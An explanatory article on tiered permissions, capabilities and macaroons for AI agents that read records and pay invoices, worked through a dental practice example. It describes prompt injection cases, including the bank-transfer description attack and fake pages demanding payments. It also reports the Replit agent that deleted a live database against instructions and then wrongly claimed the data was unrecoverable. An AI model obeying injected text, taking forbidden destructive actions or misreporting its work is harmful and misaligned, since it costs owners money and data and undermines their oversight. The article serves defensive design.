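# Tiered permissions for AI agents that read records and make payments

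## Agents, accounts and the basic ideas of access control

A tiered permission model grades an AI agent's authority by how much harm an action could do. Each tier sets which actions the agent may take alone, which need a person's approval, and which it may never take. Offices have long set similar limits for their staff. For example, a clerk can order stationery, but the owner must sign for a new X-ray machine. Tiered permissions for AI agents draw on about fifty years of work on computer access control, most of it written for far more predictable programs.

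An *agent* here means a language model, connected to software tools, that chooses and carries out the steps of a task. *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services* (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, 2026) similarly describes agents that rely on large language models to reason, plan, make decisions and act without human intervention.

By itself, a language model only produces text. It affects the outside world through a *tool call*, which is one request by the agent to outside software. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) describe how this works. The developer gives the model descriptions of the available tools. The model writes a structured request that names a tool and fills in its values, such as an amount and an account number. The surrounding program carries out the request and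 adds the result to the model's input, and the model then chooses its next step. Reading a record counts as a tool call, as paying a bill does, because the agent may lack permission for either.

### A dental practice with three invoices to pay

Suppose a dental practice uses an agent as an office assistant. The agent can read patient billing records, supplier orders and bank transactions, and it can send payments from the practice's bank account. On Monday the practice manager types, "Pay the lab invoices due this week if they match our orders." Three invoices are due to the laboratory that makes the practice's crowns and bridges, for €420, €610 and €1,150.

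The practice lets the agent make payments of up to €1,000 each without approval, and a person must approve anything larger. The agent's payments in a week, including approved ones, may total at most €2,500. Payees must be on a list that only a person can change. If all three invoices match the orders, the agent can pay the €420 and €610 invoices by itself but needs approval for the €1,150 one. Together they come to €2,180, which leaves €320 of the weekly limit.

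To do the job, the agent might fetch the invoices, look up the orders, search the bank transactions to check that nobody has already paid, and then send the payments one at a time. The manager's single sentence becomes a series of separate requests to the bank, and the model fills in the amount and account number in each one.

### The same password in different hands

Many firms already let software use their bank accounts. A payroll program, for example, may have a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. Surapani and colleagues point out that a conventional service account runs a stable program against resources specified in advance. A programmer can read the payroll code and list every kind of action it will take with the bank password. Nobody can make such a list for an agent, because it turns a goal into tool calls while it is running.

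*The Agent Access Model* (Silverlock, 2026), a paper for the network company Cloudflare, adds some practical differences. An agent's task may last minutes, while keys issued to long-lived software often last far longer and sit in logs and memory where a thief can find them. Agents also work faster than alarms tuned to human behaviour, so an agent with a database connection and a route to the internet can copy out a whole table before such an alarm reacts.

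An agent that can choose its own steps can cause trouble even without an attacker. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the agency responsible for the country's cyber security, described an agent that removed another customer from a gym's waiting list to fulfil its user's request. The user had not explicitly approved that step, and the agent could not undo it.

An agent also reads text written by strangers, which causes most of the security problems. *Prompt injection* is text placed in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. David C (2025), a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with SQL injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent this completely because a database engine can keep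 commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, including both the user's request and a stranger's document. A job applicant can therefore hide a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve the application, and the software may comply.

*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) argues that a web page's author has authority over what the page contains but not over the task of a user whose agent reads it, so the author has no right to give that agent orders.

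Bank transactions can carry this risk, as web pages and emails do. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, report a test by their security firm, Blue41, on the assistant of a large European digital bank. The testers sent €0.02 to a customer's account and wrote an injection in the transfer's description field. When the customer asked for an overview of recent transactions, the assistant fetched that record too, and the injected text could turn its reply into a personalised phishing message. Transaction records look like a firm's own data, but anyone who can send the firm a tiny payment can write text in them. The dental practice's agent reads the same kind of field and can also make payments.

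*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Ahmad, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts at indirect prompt injection against 13 leading models. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, with at least one success against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

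Newer models resist prompt injection better. *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* (The Decoder, 2026) reports Anthropic's test results for Claude Opus 5. No attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and on a broader test that allowed the attacker 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

A small firm, however, may not be running the best model. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) summarises a test of 27 models in which injected text presented a forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the action in 60% of trials on average, against 19% for the 15 flagship models. The trials ran in a sandbox with no real money at stake, and rates varied widely between individual models.

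Criminals have started trying this outside the laboratory. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found a fake software documentation page with hidden instructions for agents to buy a $3 licence key. Zscaler ran its own test agent on the page with 26 models, four of which made the payment. It is less clear whether any agent in ordinary use has paid. According to *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* (SC Media, 2026), the attacker's wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount demanded on the page.

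The contest figures come from people trying hard to break the models, so they don't predict how many of the practice's invoices will go wrong. But an attacker can try hard too, and each attempt costs only two cents. A 2% failure rate, though respectable for a model, is therefore poor protection for a bank account.

### Proving who you are and being allowed to pay

When the practice manager logs in to the bank with a password and a code from a phone, the bank checks that this is the manager, which is called *authentication*. The bank then decides whether the manager may send €1,150 from the practice's account, which is called *authorisation*. It can be certain of the manager's identity and still refuse the payment, because the owner has ruled that only the owner may make large payments. *Access control* is the set of rules and mechanisms the bank uses to express and enforce such decisions.

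*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines authenticating as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorising as granting access to certain information. The distinction becomes pressing once the manager gives the bank password to an agent. The bank then authenticates every request as the manager's, and the agent can make any payment the manager could. The bank cannot tell from a successful login whether the manager wanted a particular payment.

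Firms can avoid sharing the password by giving the agent an *access token*, a credential that a service issues to a program and accepts as proof of delegated permission. The token usually carries one or more *scopes*, which are named permissions such as "read transactions" or "send payments". Scopes are poorly suited to agents because they usually specify a kind of action without limiting the amount or the recipient.

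### Least privilege and complete mediation

Saltzer and Schroeder also set out eight principles for designing protection mechanisms, and two of them underlie nearly all current proposals for agents.

*Least privilege* is the principle that every program and every user should work with only the privileges the job requires. The main reason is to limit damage, because a program that goes wrong can misuse only the authority it has. Investigators also have fewer programs to examine after something goes wrong.

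To carry out the manager's instruction to pay the lab, the agent needs the invoices, the orders and the bank transactions. It does not need patient billing records, so under this principle it should not be able to open them for this task. In practice, developers tend to grant more access than that. Surapani and colleagues observe that an agent's value lies in its flexibility, which tempts developers to hand over a broad set of tools and credentials at the start. On timing, Silverlock notes that firms often review their employees' permissions every quarter, whereas an agent that exists for ten minutes needs the right permissions for those ten minutes.

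In guidance issued in May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its international partners recommend strictly controlling agents' privileges and limiting agents to low-risk tasks. A practice that lets an agent pay its bills has arguably already gone beyond low-risk tasks, so it depends even more on strict privilege controls.

*Complete mediation* requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of reusing the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. For the practice, this means checking the €610 payment separately, even though the €420 payment went through a moment earlier. The check has to cover the amount and the payee as well as the type of request.

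Mellafe Zuvic read the public source code of three common toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payments company. All three let a developer restrict which tools an agent can use, but by default none checks the values in each call against a fixed policy and blocks the call if the check fails. They may check a value's format, but a thief's account number would pass that check. Developers can add the missing policy check themselves, so the finding applies only when they have not.

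### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) is the classic account of a program misusing authority on someone else's behalf. The events took place in the late 1970s at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. One of the programs it offered was a compiler, which translates a programmer's code into a form the machine can run. Users could name a file for the compiler to write debugging output to.

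Tymshare's staff also wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so they had the compiler write these to a file in its own directory and gave it permission to write to any file there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

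Hardy looked for a faulty line of code but found none. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until someone gave the compiler its extra permission. Rejecting output to the billing file by name would have left other sensitive files exposed, and banning output to the whole directory would have blocked users with a legitimate reason to write there.

Hardy thought the underlying problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and could not specify which one it was using for a given file. A *confused deputy* is a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks that authority. Tymshare first added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy came to favour capabilities, which are references that both name a file and carry the permission to use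 it.

An agent that pays invoices can be misused in a similar way to the compiler. An invoice might contain a line stating that the lab has changed banks and that payment should go to a new account. Whoever wrote the line has no authority over the practice's money, but the agent does. If it follows the line, the bank receives a valid request from a program with permission to pay. Surapani and colleagues identify several differences from Hardy's case. The agent's authority comes through a longer chain of people and programs, and the attacker's request arrives as content inside a document instead of as an explicit command. The agent's decisions are also probabilistic. Hardy's compiler would have overwritten the file every time, while an agent may ignore the line about the new account in nine invoices and follow it in the tenth.

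Some writers use the term more narrowly. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy attack as one in which the user who gives the order lacks a permission that the agent holds. For example, an employee without access to the personnel database might ask an agent for everyone's salary. This is close to what happened at Tymshare, and the remedy is for the agent to act with the user's permissions instead of its own. That remedy would not protect the practice from the altered invoice, because the manager who gave the instruction has permission to pay.

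David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, doubts that anyone will fully remove the confusion, and so advises limiting what a confused model can do. David C also passes on a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. This rule is too strict for the dental practice. The lab has no authority to move the practice's money, so an agent that had read the lab's invoice could not move it either, and could not do the job the manager gave it.

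The practice needs to limit both the disclosure of patient billing records to people who should not see them and the loss of money. The payment limits cap the loss of money but do nothing to prevent disclosure. If a single agent can both read records and make payments, what it reads can influence what it pays. Using two agents would separate these risks more. An agent that could read but not pay might still leak a patient's bill, but nothing written in an invoice could cause it to transfer money. A second agent would pay only what the manager typed in and would never see the invoice's wording.

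Low spending ceilings alone will not fix this. Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media that the attackers may have kept their demands between $1 and $5 to stay within agents' typical spending limits. The practice's €1,000 ceiling would allow such a payment, but its payee list would block it, provided the agent cannot add names to the list.

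## How actions are sorted into tiers

To place an operation in a tier, someone has to estimate its possible harm before the agent acts. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* advises developers to rate each tool low, medium or high. The rating depends on whether the tool only reads or can also change things, whether anyone can reverse its effects, which account permissions it needs and how much money is involved. The rating can then trigger a response, such as a pause for further checks. *SoK* (2025), a review of trust and authorisation in language-model agents, similarly considers how confidential the data is, how hard the operation is to reverse and how far its effects could spread.

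### What makes an operation risky

Some mistakes are easier to undo than others. The practice can delete a draft payment, but it may never recover a transfer once a thief has withdrawn the money, and it cannot undo the disclosure of a patient's bill to a stranger. Someone who knows the system should judge in advance which actions are reversible, because the agent may get it wrong. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides, recounts how an agent on the coding platform Replit erased a live database in July 2025, despite repeated instructions to freeze the code. The agent then reported that nobody could restore the data, but a restore worked.

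The possible loss from a request depends on its values as well as on the tool. The practice's agent would use the same bank function to send €420 or €42,000. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (Younesi, 2026) therefore assigns a tier to each tool call with its values filled in. The four tiers run from R0, for calls that only read, to R3, for calls that destroy something or are hard to reverse. Reading a few records and exporting all of them can fall in different tiers even with the same tool.

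Data sensitivity matters even when an action moves no money. A list of order numbers would interest few people, while patient billing records show who had which treatment and who still owes money.

The recipient can matter more than the amount. Paying €420 into the lab's usual account is routine, but sending the same amount to an account that first appeared in this morning's invoice may mean paying a thief. The recipient matters for data too. Younesi puts renaming one of the user's own files in R1 and sharing a file with an outsider in R2.

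It also matters whether untrusted text influenced the request. This criterion concerns the chance that something has gone wrong, while the other four concern the damage if it has. Surapani and colleagues include it among the factors a system should weigh before each tool call. They also propose that an agent that has read untrusted content should need fresh authorisation before it changes anything. Applied strictly, this rule would send every lab payment to the manager, because the agent has to read the lab's invoice to match it with an order. They also suggest stricter rules for values derived from untrusted text, which would suit the practice better. The agent could pay an account on the practice's own payee list, but not one whose number it had copied from the invoice.

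The practice still has to turn five answers into one tier. It is safer to base the tier on the worst answer than on the average, because averaging could let a reassuring answer on one criterion hide an alarming answer on another. For example, a €5 payment to an unknown account does well on size but badly on recipient, so its average looks moderate.

Stanford University's *Know Your Risks* puts an AI system in its high tier if the system acts on sensitive data, can work across the university's main systems without human oversight, or can do things that are hard to reverse. Any one of these is enough. Stanford uses the same "any of the following" wording for its low tier, but it can hardly mean this literally, because almost every system has some low-risk feature.

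Surapani and colleagues add that a risk score should not replace a flat prohibition. For example, the agent may not itself add the payee, however small the payment.

### A scheme for the dental practice

Applying these criteria to the practice gives five kinds of authority.

| Authority | What it covers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Read selected fields | Amounts, dates, order numbers and payees from invoices, orders and bank transactions | The agent alone |
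| Read full records | Complete patient bills, and bank transactions with their description fields | The agent alone, for tasks that need them |
| Prepare a payment | A draft showing the amount, payee and invoice number | The agent drafts it and a person releases it |
| Pay within limits | Payments of up to €1,000 to listed payees, within the weekly total | The agent alone |
| Reserved acts | Adding a payee or raising a limit | A person only |

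To pay the lab, the agent needs access to selected fields and authority to pay within limits. The €1,150 payment is over the limit, so the agent can only prepare it.

Only people may add payees under this practice, because adding one weakens the protection on every later payment. An agent that could add payees might add a thief's account on Monday and pay it on Tuesday, and the payment would comply with every rule. The restriction applies even though adding a payee moves no money and may take only a single line in a settings file.

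### Why the tiers do not form one ladder

Numbering these kinds of authority from one to five and giving each agent a single number implies that each tier includes everything below it. An agent that may pay the lab could then also read full patient records, which it does not need to make the payment.

Reading and paying are separate kinds of authority, so a permission is better written as a pair, (r, p). The read level r is 0 for no access, 1 for selected fields and 2 for full records. The payment level p is 0 for no payments, 1 for preparing drafts and 2 for also paying within limits. Reserved acts have no level because no agent may perform them.

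A permission (r, p), with read level r and payment level p, is at or below (r′, p′) exactly when r ≤ r′ and p ≤ p′. For example, (1, 1) is below (1, 2) because the read levels are equal and the second permission allows more payment.

An agent that answers patients' billing questions might hold (2, 0), while one that pays suppliers holds (1, 2). The billing agent can read more and the paying agent can pay more, so neither outranks the other. Mathematicians call an ordering that allows this a *partial order*. Three read levels and three payment levels give nine possible permissions, which form 36 pairs. In nine of those pairs, neither permission outranks the other.

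If one agent does both jobs, it needs the higher level in each component of the pair, (2, 2), which is more authority than either job requires. The practice's assistant currently has this authority, since it can read patient billing records and make payments.

A firm may want to forbid a combination of permissions even when it allows each one separately. At an invented software company described in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026), an agent cannot have permission both to read the company database and to send external email or make web requests. If a task seems to need both, the system removes the email and web permissions. The practice could rule out (2, 2) in the same way, but it would then need two agents.

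### Why read-only is not automatically the safest tier

Many schemes treat reading as safe. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) defines read-only tools as low-risk and lets the agent see them without meeting any authorisation condition. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) sorts 968 tools by keyword and puts 920 of them in the low tier, including tools for accessing financial data. Treating reading as safe makes sense if the concern is damage to the records, which reading leaves unchanged, but it makes much less sense if the concern is disclosure.

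An agent that holds (2, 0) is not clearly safer than one that holds (0, 1), even though it cannot pay anyone. It can see every patient's bill, so it could put one patient's bill into a reply to another patient, and nobody could take it back. It could also pass on an attacker's message to the person it is helping, as the two-cent test at the European bank showed. The (0, 1) agent sees no records. It turns details the manager types into draft payments, which a person must release, so at worst it produces a bad draft that a careless manager lets through.

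Other schemes take account of what the agent reads. *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses five levels and reserves the lowest for read-only tools without sensitive access. Access to sensitive data is in the third level, along with lasting changes to stored data. Noyan treats both reading the company database and sending external email as high-risk. Stanford names the loss of sensitive data as the main risk of assistants that work for one person.

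### Payment tiers in practice

Meow's *What Is the Safest Way to Give an AI Agent Access* describes the company's tiers for business accounts that agents can operate. A read-only agent can check balances and transaction history. A request-to-spend agent prepares payments, and the account holder approves or rejects them before any money moves. An agent with full autonomy makes payments by itself, and Meow offers this only to customers who explicitly accept the risks. Each agent has its own key with its own permissions, and the customer can revoke any key instantly.

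These tiers mainly grade payment authority. In the notation above, they resemble payment levels 0, 1 and 2, with no choice about how much of the transaction history the agent sees. They also fit the practice's rules poorly, because the manager would have to approve all three lab invoices under request-to-spend and none under full autonomy. None of the three tiers allows anything in between, though the settings on individual keys may.

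European law on open banking, which lets customers give outside companies access to their bank accounts, separates reading from paying. Article 67 of *Directive (EU) 2015/2366 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2015) covers account information services, which might show a customer's balances at several banks in one place. Article 66 covers payment initiation services, which start a payment from the customer's account. Customers have a right to use each kind of service if the account is accessible online.

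Legislators wrote these articles for companies, but the split between reading and paying works just as well for agents. A customer can want one service without the other, so it would be odd to treat permission to pay as a higher level of permission to read.

The split should remain when the law is replaced. Clifford Chance's *Impact of PSD3* (2026) reports that the final agreed texts of the new package appeared on 23 April 2026 and that formal adoption was then expected by early summer. According to Mondaq's *EU reaches compromise on PSD3 and PSR*, both kinds of provider keep their right to access payment accounts.

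Surapani and colleagues propose a pattern they call *risk-tiered composition*, in which an action's risk also determines who checks it. For low-risk reads, the agent uses a narrow access token and the system keeps a log. For medium-risk operations, the service that holds the data or account checks both the agent and the user behind it. High-risk actions, including payments, deletions, permission changes and messages to outsiders, need fresh approval from the owner. Surapani and colleagues base the pattern on a literature review and do not test it.

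Under this pattern the manager would have to approve even the €420 payment. Stanford also recommends human approval for spending, and UT Austin recommends it for any external action with serious consequences. The dental practice is more permissive than all three. Its main justification for letting the agent pay alone is the payee list. If the list is sound, a payment made without approval can only go to a firm the practice already deals with, which will probably return money sent by mistake.

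### Asking for more confidence before granting more power

Noyan's scheme chooses permissions separately for each task. A fixed list limits which permissions an agent in each department may hold. A *classifier*, a model that sorts inputs into categories, then estimates from the task description which of those permissions the task needs. Finally, the system applies the rules against dangerous combinations. The agent cannot influence the classifier's decision, so it cannot gain more access by inventing reasons for needing it.

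Permissions fall into three risk tiers. The system denies Tier 1 permissions by default, grants Tier 2 with a justification, and grants Tier 3 by default. The classifier gives each permission a confidence score, and the system requires a higher score for riskier permissions. For example, reading the company database requires a higher score than reading the internal wiki.

A simple calculation shows why unequal thresholds make sense. Let q be the probability that the task needs a permission, C the harm from granting it unnecessarily, and B the harm from withholding it when it is needed. The expected harm is (1 − q)C from granting and qB from withholding, so granting does less expected harm when q > C/(B + C). If B and C are both 1, the threshold is 50%. If C rises to 3 and B stays at 1, the threshold rises to 75%. The 3 matches the weighting in Noyan's severity score, which counts an unnecessary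 Tier 1 grant three times as heavily as a Tier 3 one.

The calculation assumes that nobody is trying to fool the classifier. Noyan acknowledges that an attacker who can influence the task description may cause the classifier to grant more permissions. The department's list and the combination rules still limit the damage.

Noyan had not yet trained the classifier when the paper appeared, so the results concern only the training dataset. It contains 600 requests that employees might make at the invented company, which has six departments. A language model wrote the requests without seeing the list of 15 permissions. In a separate pass, a language model labelled each request with the fewest permissions it needed.

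A human reviewer then labelled 60 of the requests independently, which gave 688 yes-or-no decisions to compare. The two sets of labels agreed on 97.1% of them. This figure overstates how well the model did, because most requests need only a few permissions and "no" is usually right. But Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was still 0.917 out of a possible 1. The model granted too much at a rate of 1.3% and too little at a rate of 8.1%.

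The reviewer then went through the 20 disagreements and blamed the human labels for 10, the model for 8 and neither for 2. After the labels were corrected, the rate of granting too much fell to 0.2% and the rate of granting too little fell to 4.4%. The earlier figures are the safer guide, because the model had not changed and the person who corrected the labels had also written them.

### A few tiers or many

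People have to choose and understand the tiers, which is a good reason to have few of them. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent framework with only two. The agent's built-in tools run freely, and each use of an external tool needs the user's consent. This is easy to understand, but looking up a supplier order and sending €42,000 could both fall into the second tier, and a manager who has just approved twenty lookups may approve the payment without thinking.

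More detailed choices are hard for people to get right. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) reports a user study of data-sharing permissions for agents. In the study, 97.0% of participants granted too much access at least once and 91.1% granted too little at least once, so at least 88% made both kinds of mistake.

Raters often disagree about fine gradations of risk. Li and colleagues had three language models sort 6,108 tools into five risk levels, and settled the models' larger disagreements themselves. A human expert then rated a random sample of 150 tools without seeing the labels. The expert chose the same level for 60.0% of them and a level no more than one away for 77.3%. Most of the larger disagreements between the expert and the labels concerned tools with vaguely described access to personal, financial or health data, which the expert rated more cautiously.

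Using fewer levels may not solve this. Noyan's model and reviewer also rated the sensitivity of the data in each task as low, medium or high, and they too agreed only 60% of the time. Most of the disagreement involved the medium level. They agreed closely, however, about which permissions each task needed. The comparison is rough and the sample small, but people seem to find it easier to judge whether a task needs the database than how sensitive the task is.

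Finer tiers can avoid granting authority that nobody needs. The pairs used above are still coarse, because one read level covers patient bills, supplier orders and bank transactions. If each type of record had its own three read levels, alongside the three payment levels, there would be 3⁴ = 81 possible combinations. The lab job could then read selected fields from orders and transactions and pay within limits, without any access to patient bills.

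The practice could define a few named roles, such as "pay suppliers" and "answer billing questions", so that managers don't have to choose among 81 options. Each role would stand for a detailed set of permissions that someone has worked out in advance. The manager would see two or three choices, while the software enforced much narrower limits.

Working out those sets takes trial and error. When Noyan first checked the 600 requests against the departments' lists, in 46 cases a plausible request needed a permission that the department could not have. The finance department, for example, had no access to the issue tracker. Noyan expanded the lists in three places, clarified the company policy in two and generated the requests again, which left three such cases.

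Existing products may not make this work easy. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 proposed systems for setting permissions user by user and compared them with five commercial agents. They found sizable gaps in usability, transparency and user control.

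## How capabilities grant and narrow authority

Software needs a way to hold the permissions behind a role such as "pay suppliers", pass them on and withdraw them. Capabilities, the references that Hardy came to favour, are one answer. A *capability* is unforgeable, and it both names a resource and carries the authority to use it. (CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection, uses the word differently, for labels on data.)

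Capabilities date from the 1960s, when computers began to run several people's programs at once. In one early design, every computation had its own list of capabilities. Each entry pointed to an object, such as a segment of memory, and recorded what the computation could do with it. A computation could not use anything missing from its list. *Early Capability Architectures* describes how one program controlled another below it. GRANT copied a capability into the lower program's list with specified access rights, and UNGRANT deleted it. A program that could read and write a file could therefore start a helper that could only read it. Passing on less authority than one holds is called *attenuation*.

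### Access lists and ambient authority

Most systems use access lists instead of capabilities. An access list belongs to a resource and names who may use it. In a table with a row for each program and a column for each resource, each column is a resource's access list and each row is a program's capabilities. Since both come from the same table, many people concluded that the two approaches were equivalent.

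*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) rejects the argument that access lists and capabilities are equivalent because both can represent the same table of permissions. The table shows permissions at one moment, but not how programs refer to resources or how permissions change. Under access lists, a program asks for a resource by name and the system checks that program's permissions. Someone without permission to use a resource can therefore give its name to a program that has permission, and the program may use it on their behalf. A capability system can prevent this because a reference to a resource also carries the permission to use it.

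Access lists also need a fairly stable set of users. Administrators can keep track of staff accounts, but not of programs that start and stop all day, so in practice all of a person's programs run under that person's account. Miller and colleagues knew of no access-list system that gave each running program its own permissions. If an agent runs for ten minutes and starts two helpers, all three may therefore have all of their owner's permissions.

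*Ambient authority* is authority that a program uses without selecting which permission it is relying on. Miller and colleagues compare it to a door with no key that opens by itself for the right person. An agent with the practice's bank password has ambient authority. It can pay any supplier, even while answering a question about a patient's bill.

### Removing the classic confused deputy

At Tymshare, a user supplied the name of the billing file and the compiler supplied the authority to overwrite it. The capability solution that Hardy proposed works like this:

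1. The company gives the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and for nothing else in the directory.
2. A user who wants debugging output gives the compiler a capability for the file that should receive it, instead of a name.
3. The compiler writes statistics with the company's capability and debugging output with the user's.
4. A user who wants to overwrite the billing records would have to hand over a capability for them. The user has none, and knowing the file's name does not produce one.

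With capabilities, the compiler needs no list of forbidden files. Tymshare's earlier rule for deciding whether a program could open a file had grown to fourteen "ands" and "ors".

Making the compiler choose which authority to use helps it keep the company's business apart from the user's. But Miller and colleagues point out that choosing is not enough. A program with several authorities might try each one until the request succeeded, and the original confusion would remain. Joining a file's name to the authority to use it gives firmer protection, because nobody can then point the compiler at a file without holding a capability for it.

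The same reasoning applies to the invoice with a thief's account number in it. Suppose the agent's only payment capability is "pay the lab", which the bank ties to the account on the practice's payee list. The agent then can't send money to the account number on the invoice, even if it believes the invoice is genuine.

This works only if the practice takes away the agent's bank login. An agent that keeps the password as a fallback still has all its old authority, whatever capabilities it also holds. Hardy warned that systems that added capabilities to older mechanisms sometimes had the disadvantages of both.

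### Tiers as bundles of capabilities

The practice's five kinds of authority translate into capabilities fairly directly.

| Authority | What the agent holds |
|---|---|
| Read selected fields | One reference per record type, which returns only amounts, dates, order numbers and payees |
| Read full records | A reference to the complete records a task needs, which expires with the task |
| Prepare a payment | A reference that adds a draft to the manager's queue, and none that releases it |
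| Pay within limits | One reference per listed payee, for at most €1,000 a payment, all counting towards one weekly total |
| Reserved acts | Nothing |

The last row shows why the approach is appealing. The agent has no capability for adding a payee, so it cannot make a valid request to add one, even if text it has read persuades it to try.

A role is a bundle of these references. The "pay suppliers" role has no reference to patient bills, and the "answer billing questions" role has no payment reference, so neither role lets an agent both read patient bills and make payments.

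### Macaroons: conditions that nobody can remove

Inside one computer, the operating system can stop programs from forging capabilities, but the practice and its bank communicate over the internet, where a capability has to be a string of characters. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a credential designed for this setting. A *macaroon* consists of an identifier, a list of conditions and a signature. Anyone who holds one can add conditions but cannot remove them.

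The signatures come from HMAC, a standard function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Nobody can produce the right code without the key, or work back from the code to the key. Suppose the bank issues a macaroon for paying from the practice's account, using a root key K that only the bank knows. The practice's software then adds three conditions before giving the macaroon to the agent. Each signature becomes the key for the next one:

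- s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)
- s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "payee = lab")
- s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "amount at most €1,000")
- s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "expires Friday")

The agent receives the identifier, the three conditions in readable form, and s₃. It does not receive the earlier signatures.

The agent would need s₂ to remove "expires Friday", but it has only s₃, and finding s₂ would mean working out an HMAC key from its output. It would need s₀ to rebuild the chain without "payee = lab". Changing €1,000 to €9,000 would also fail, because the altered text would no longer match the signature.

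The agent can add a condition with one calculation, without contacting the bank. To let a helper pay only the smallest invoice, it computes s₄ = HMAC(s₃, "amount at most €420") and passes on the longer list with s₄ in place of s₃.

When a payment request arrives, the bank recomputes the chain from K and compares the result with the signature it received. It then checks every condition against the request. With the agent's macaroon, the bank accepts a €610 payment to the lab on Thursday but rejects the €1,150 payment. Every condition must be met, so adding "amount at most €5,000" would not let the agent pay more.

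Anyone who holds s₀ can pay any payee, so the practice must keep the original macaroon away from the agent. Since the €1,000 condition applies to each payment separately, the bank still has to keep a running total to enforce the weekly limit.

A condition can also require confirmation from someone other than the bank. For the €1,150 invoice, a macaroon could require proof from an approval service that the manager has agreed to the payment. The service would issue that proof as a second macaroon, perhaps valid for only a few minutes, and the agent would send both to the bank.

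Macaroons take little computing time. In a Python prototype, Birgisson and colleagues measured about 16 microseconds to create one, 55 to add a condition and 96 to verify the result, so a practice could easily create a new macaroon for every invoice. The main technical drawback is that only the issuing service can verify them, because verification requires the root key, and anyone with that key could forge new ones.

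In slides, Madden (2024) gives the lack of a formal standard as a reason not to use macaroons. The slides also show a way to fit macaroons into OAuth, the common standard for access tokens, by treating its usual fields, such as scope and expiry, as conditions. A holder could then shorten a token's life but not extend it.

### Handing work to a sub-agent

An agent may pass part of a job to another agent, often called a *sub-agent*. Surapani and colleagues trace authority from the user through the firm, the main agent and any sub-agents to the tool, and argue that in a well-designed system authority only narrows along the way.

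Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, turns this into an exact rule. A permission has four parts: the resources R an agent may use, the actions A it may take, the classes of data D it may handle, and the pairs of actions X that it may not combine in one session. When an agent with permission S₁ delegates to a sub-agent whose role allows S₂, the sub-agent receives

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

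A sub-agent gets only the resources, actions and data classes allowed by both its parent agent's permissions and the permissions specified for it, but it inherits every prohibition in either set. For example, if the practice's assistant can also send email and starts a sub-agent to match invoices with orders, the sub-agent can't send email unless the permissions specified for it also allow that.

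| | Assistant | Matching role | Sub-agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Patient bills, invoices, orders, bank transactions | Invoices, orders, supplier catalogue | Invoices, orders |
| Actions | Read, draft, pay, email | Read, draft, email | Read, draft, email |
| Data classes | Patient, supplier, bank | Supplier, public | Supplier |
| Prohibited pairs | Read with email | Draft with email | Read with email, draft with email |

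The sub-agent does not get access to the supplier catalogue, although its role mentions it, because the assistant had none to pass on. It may send email, but not in a session in which it has read or drafted anything. If the rule intersected the prohibitions too, the last cell would be empty, and the assistant could escape its own ban on reading and emailing in the same session by delegating the work.

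Muruaga also sets ceilings on quantities such as the number of delegation steps, irreversible effects and total possible harm. These ceilings can only fall along the chain, and whatever a parent has already used counts against its sub-agent's limits. By default, the harm ceiling at each step is 70% of the one above it, so about a third remains after three steps. Muruaga proves that the resources a compromised sub-agent can reach never grow from one step to the next.

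That proof concerns a single chain, so it doesn't rule out overspending by several sub-agents together. If the assistant has €320 left for the week and allows each of two sub-agents to spend €320, neither has a higher limit than the assistant, but together they could spend €640. To prevent this, both have to draw on the same €320.

The tests cover a larger system that makes six checks on every tool call. The software gave the expected answer in all 99 delegation scenarios, which had chains of two to eight steps. This shows that the code follows the rules, but it is little evidence of how well the system resists attacks.

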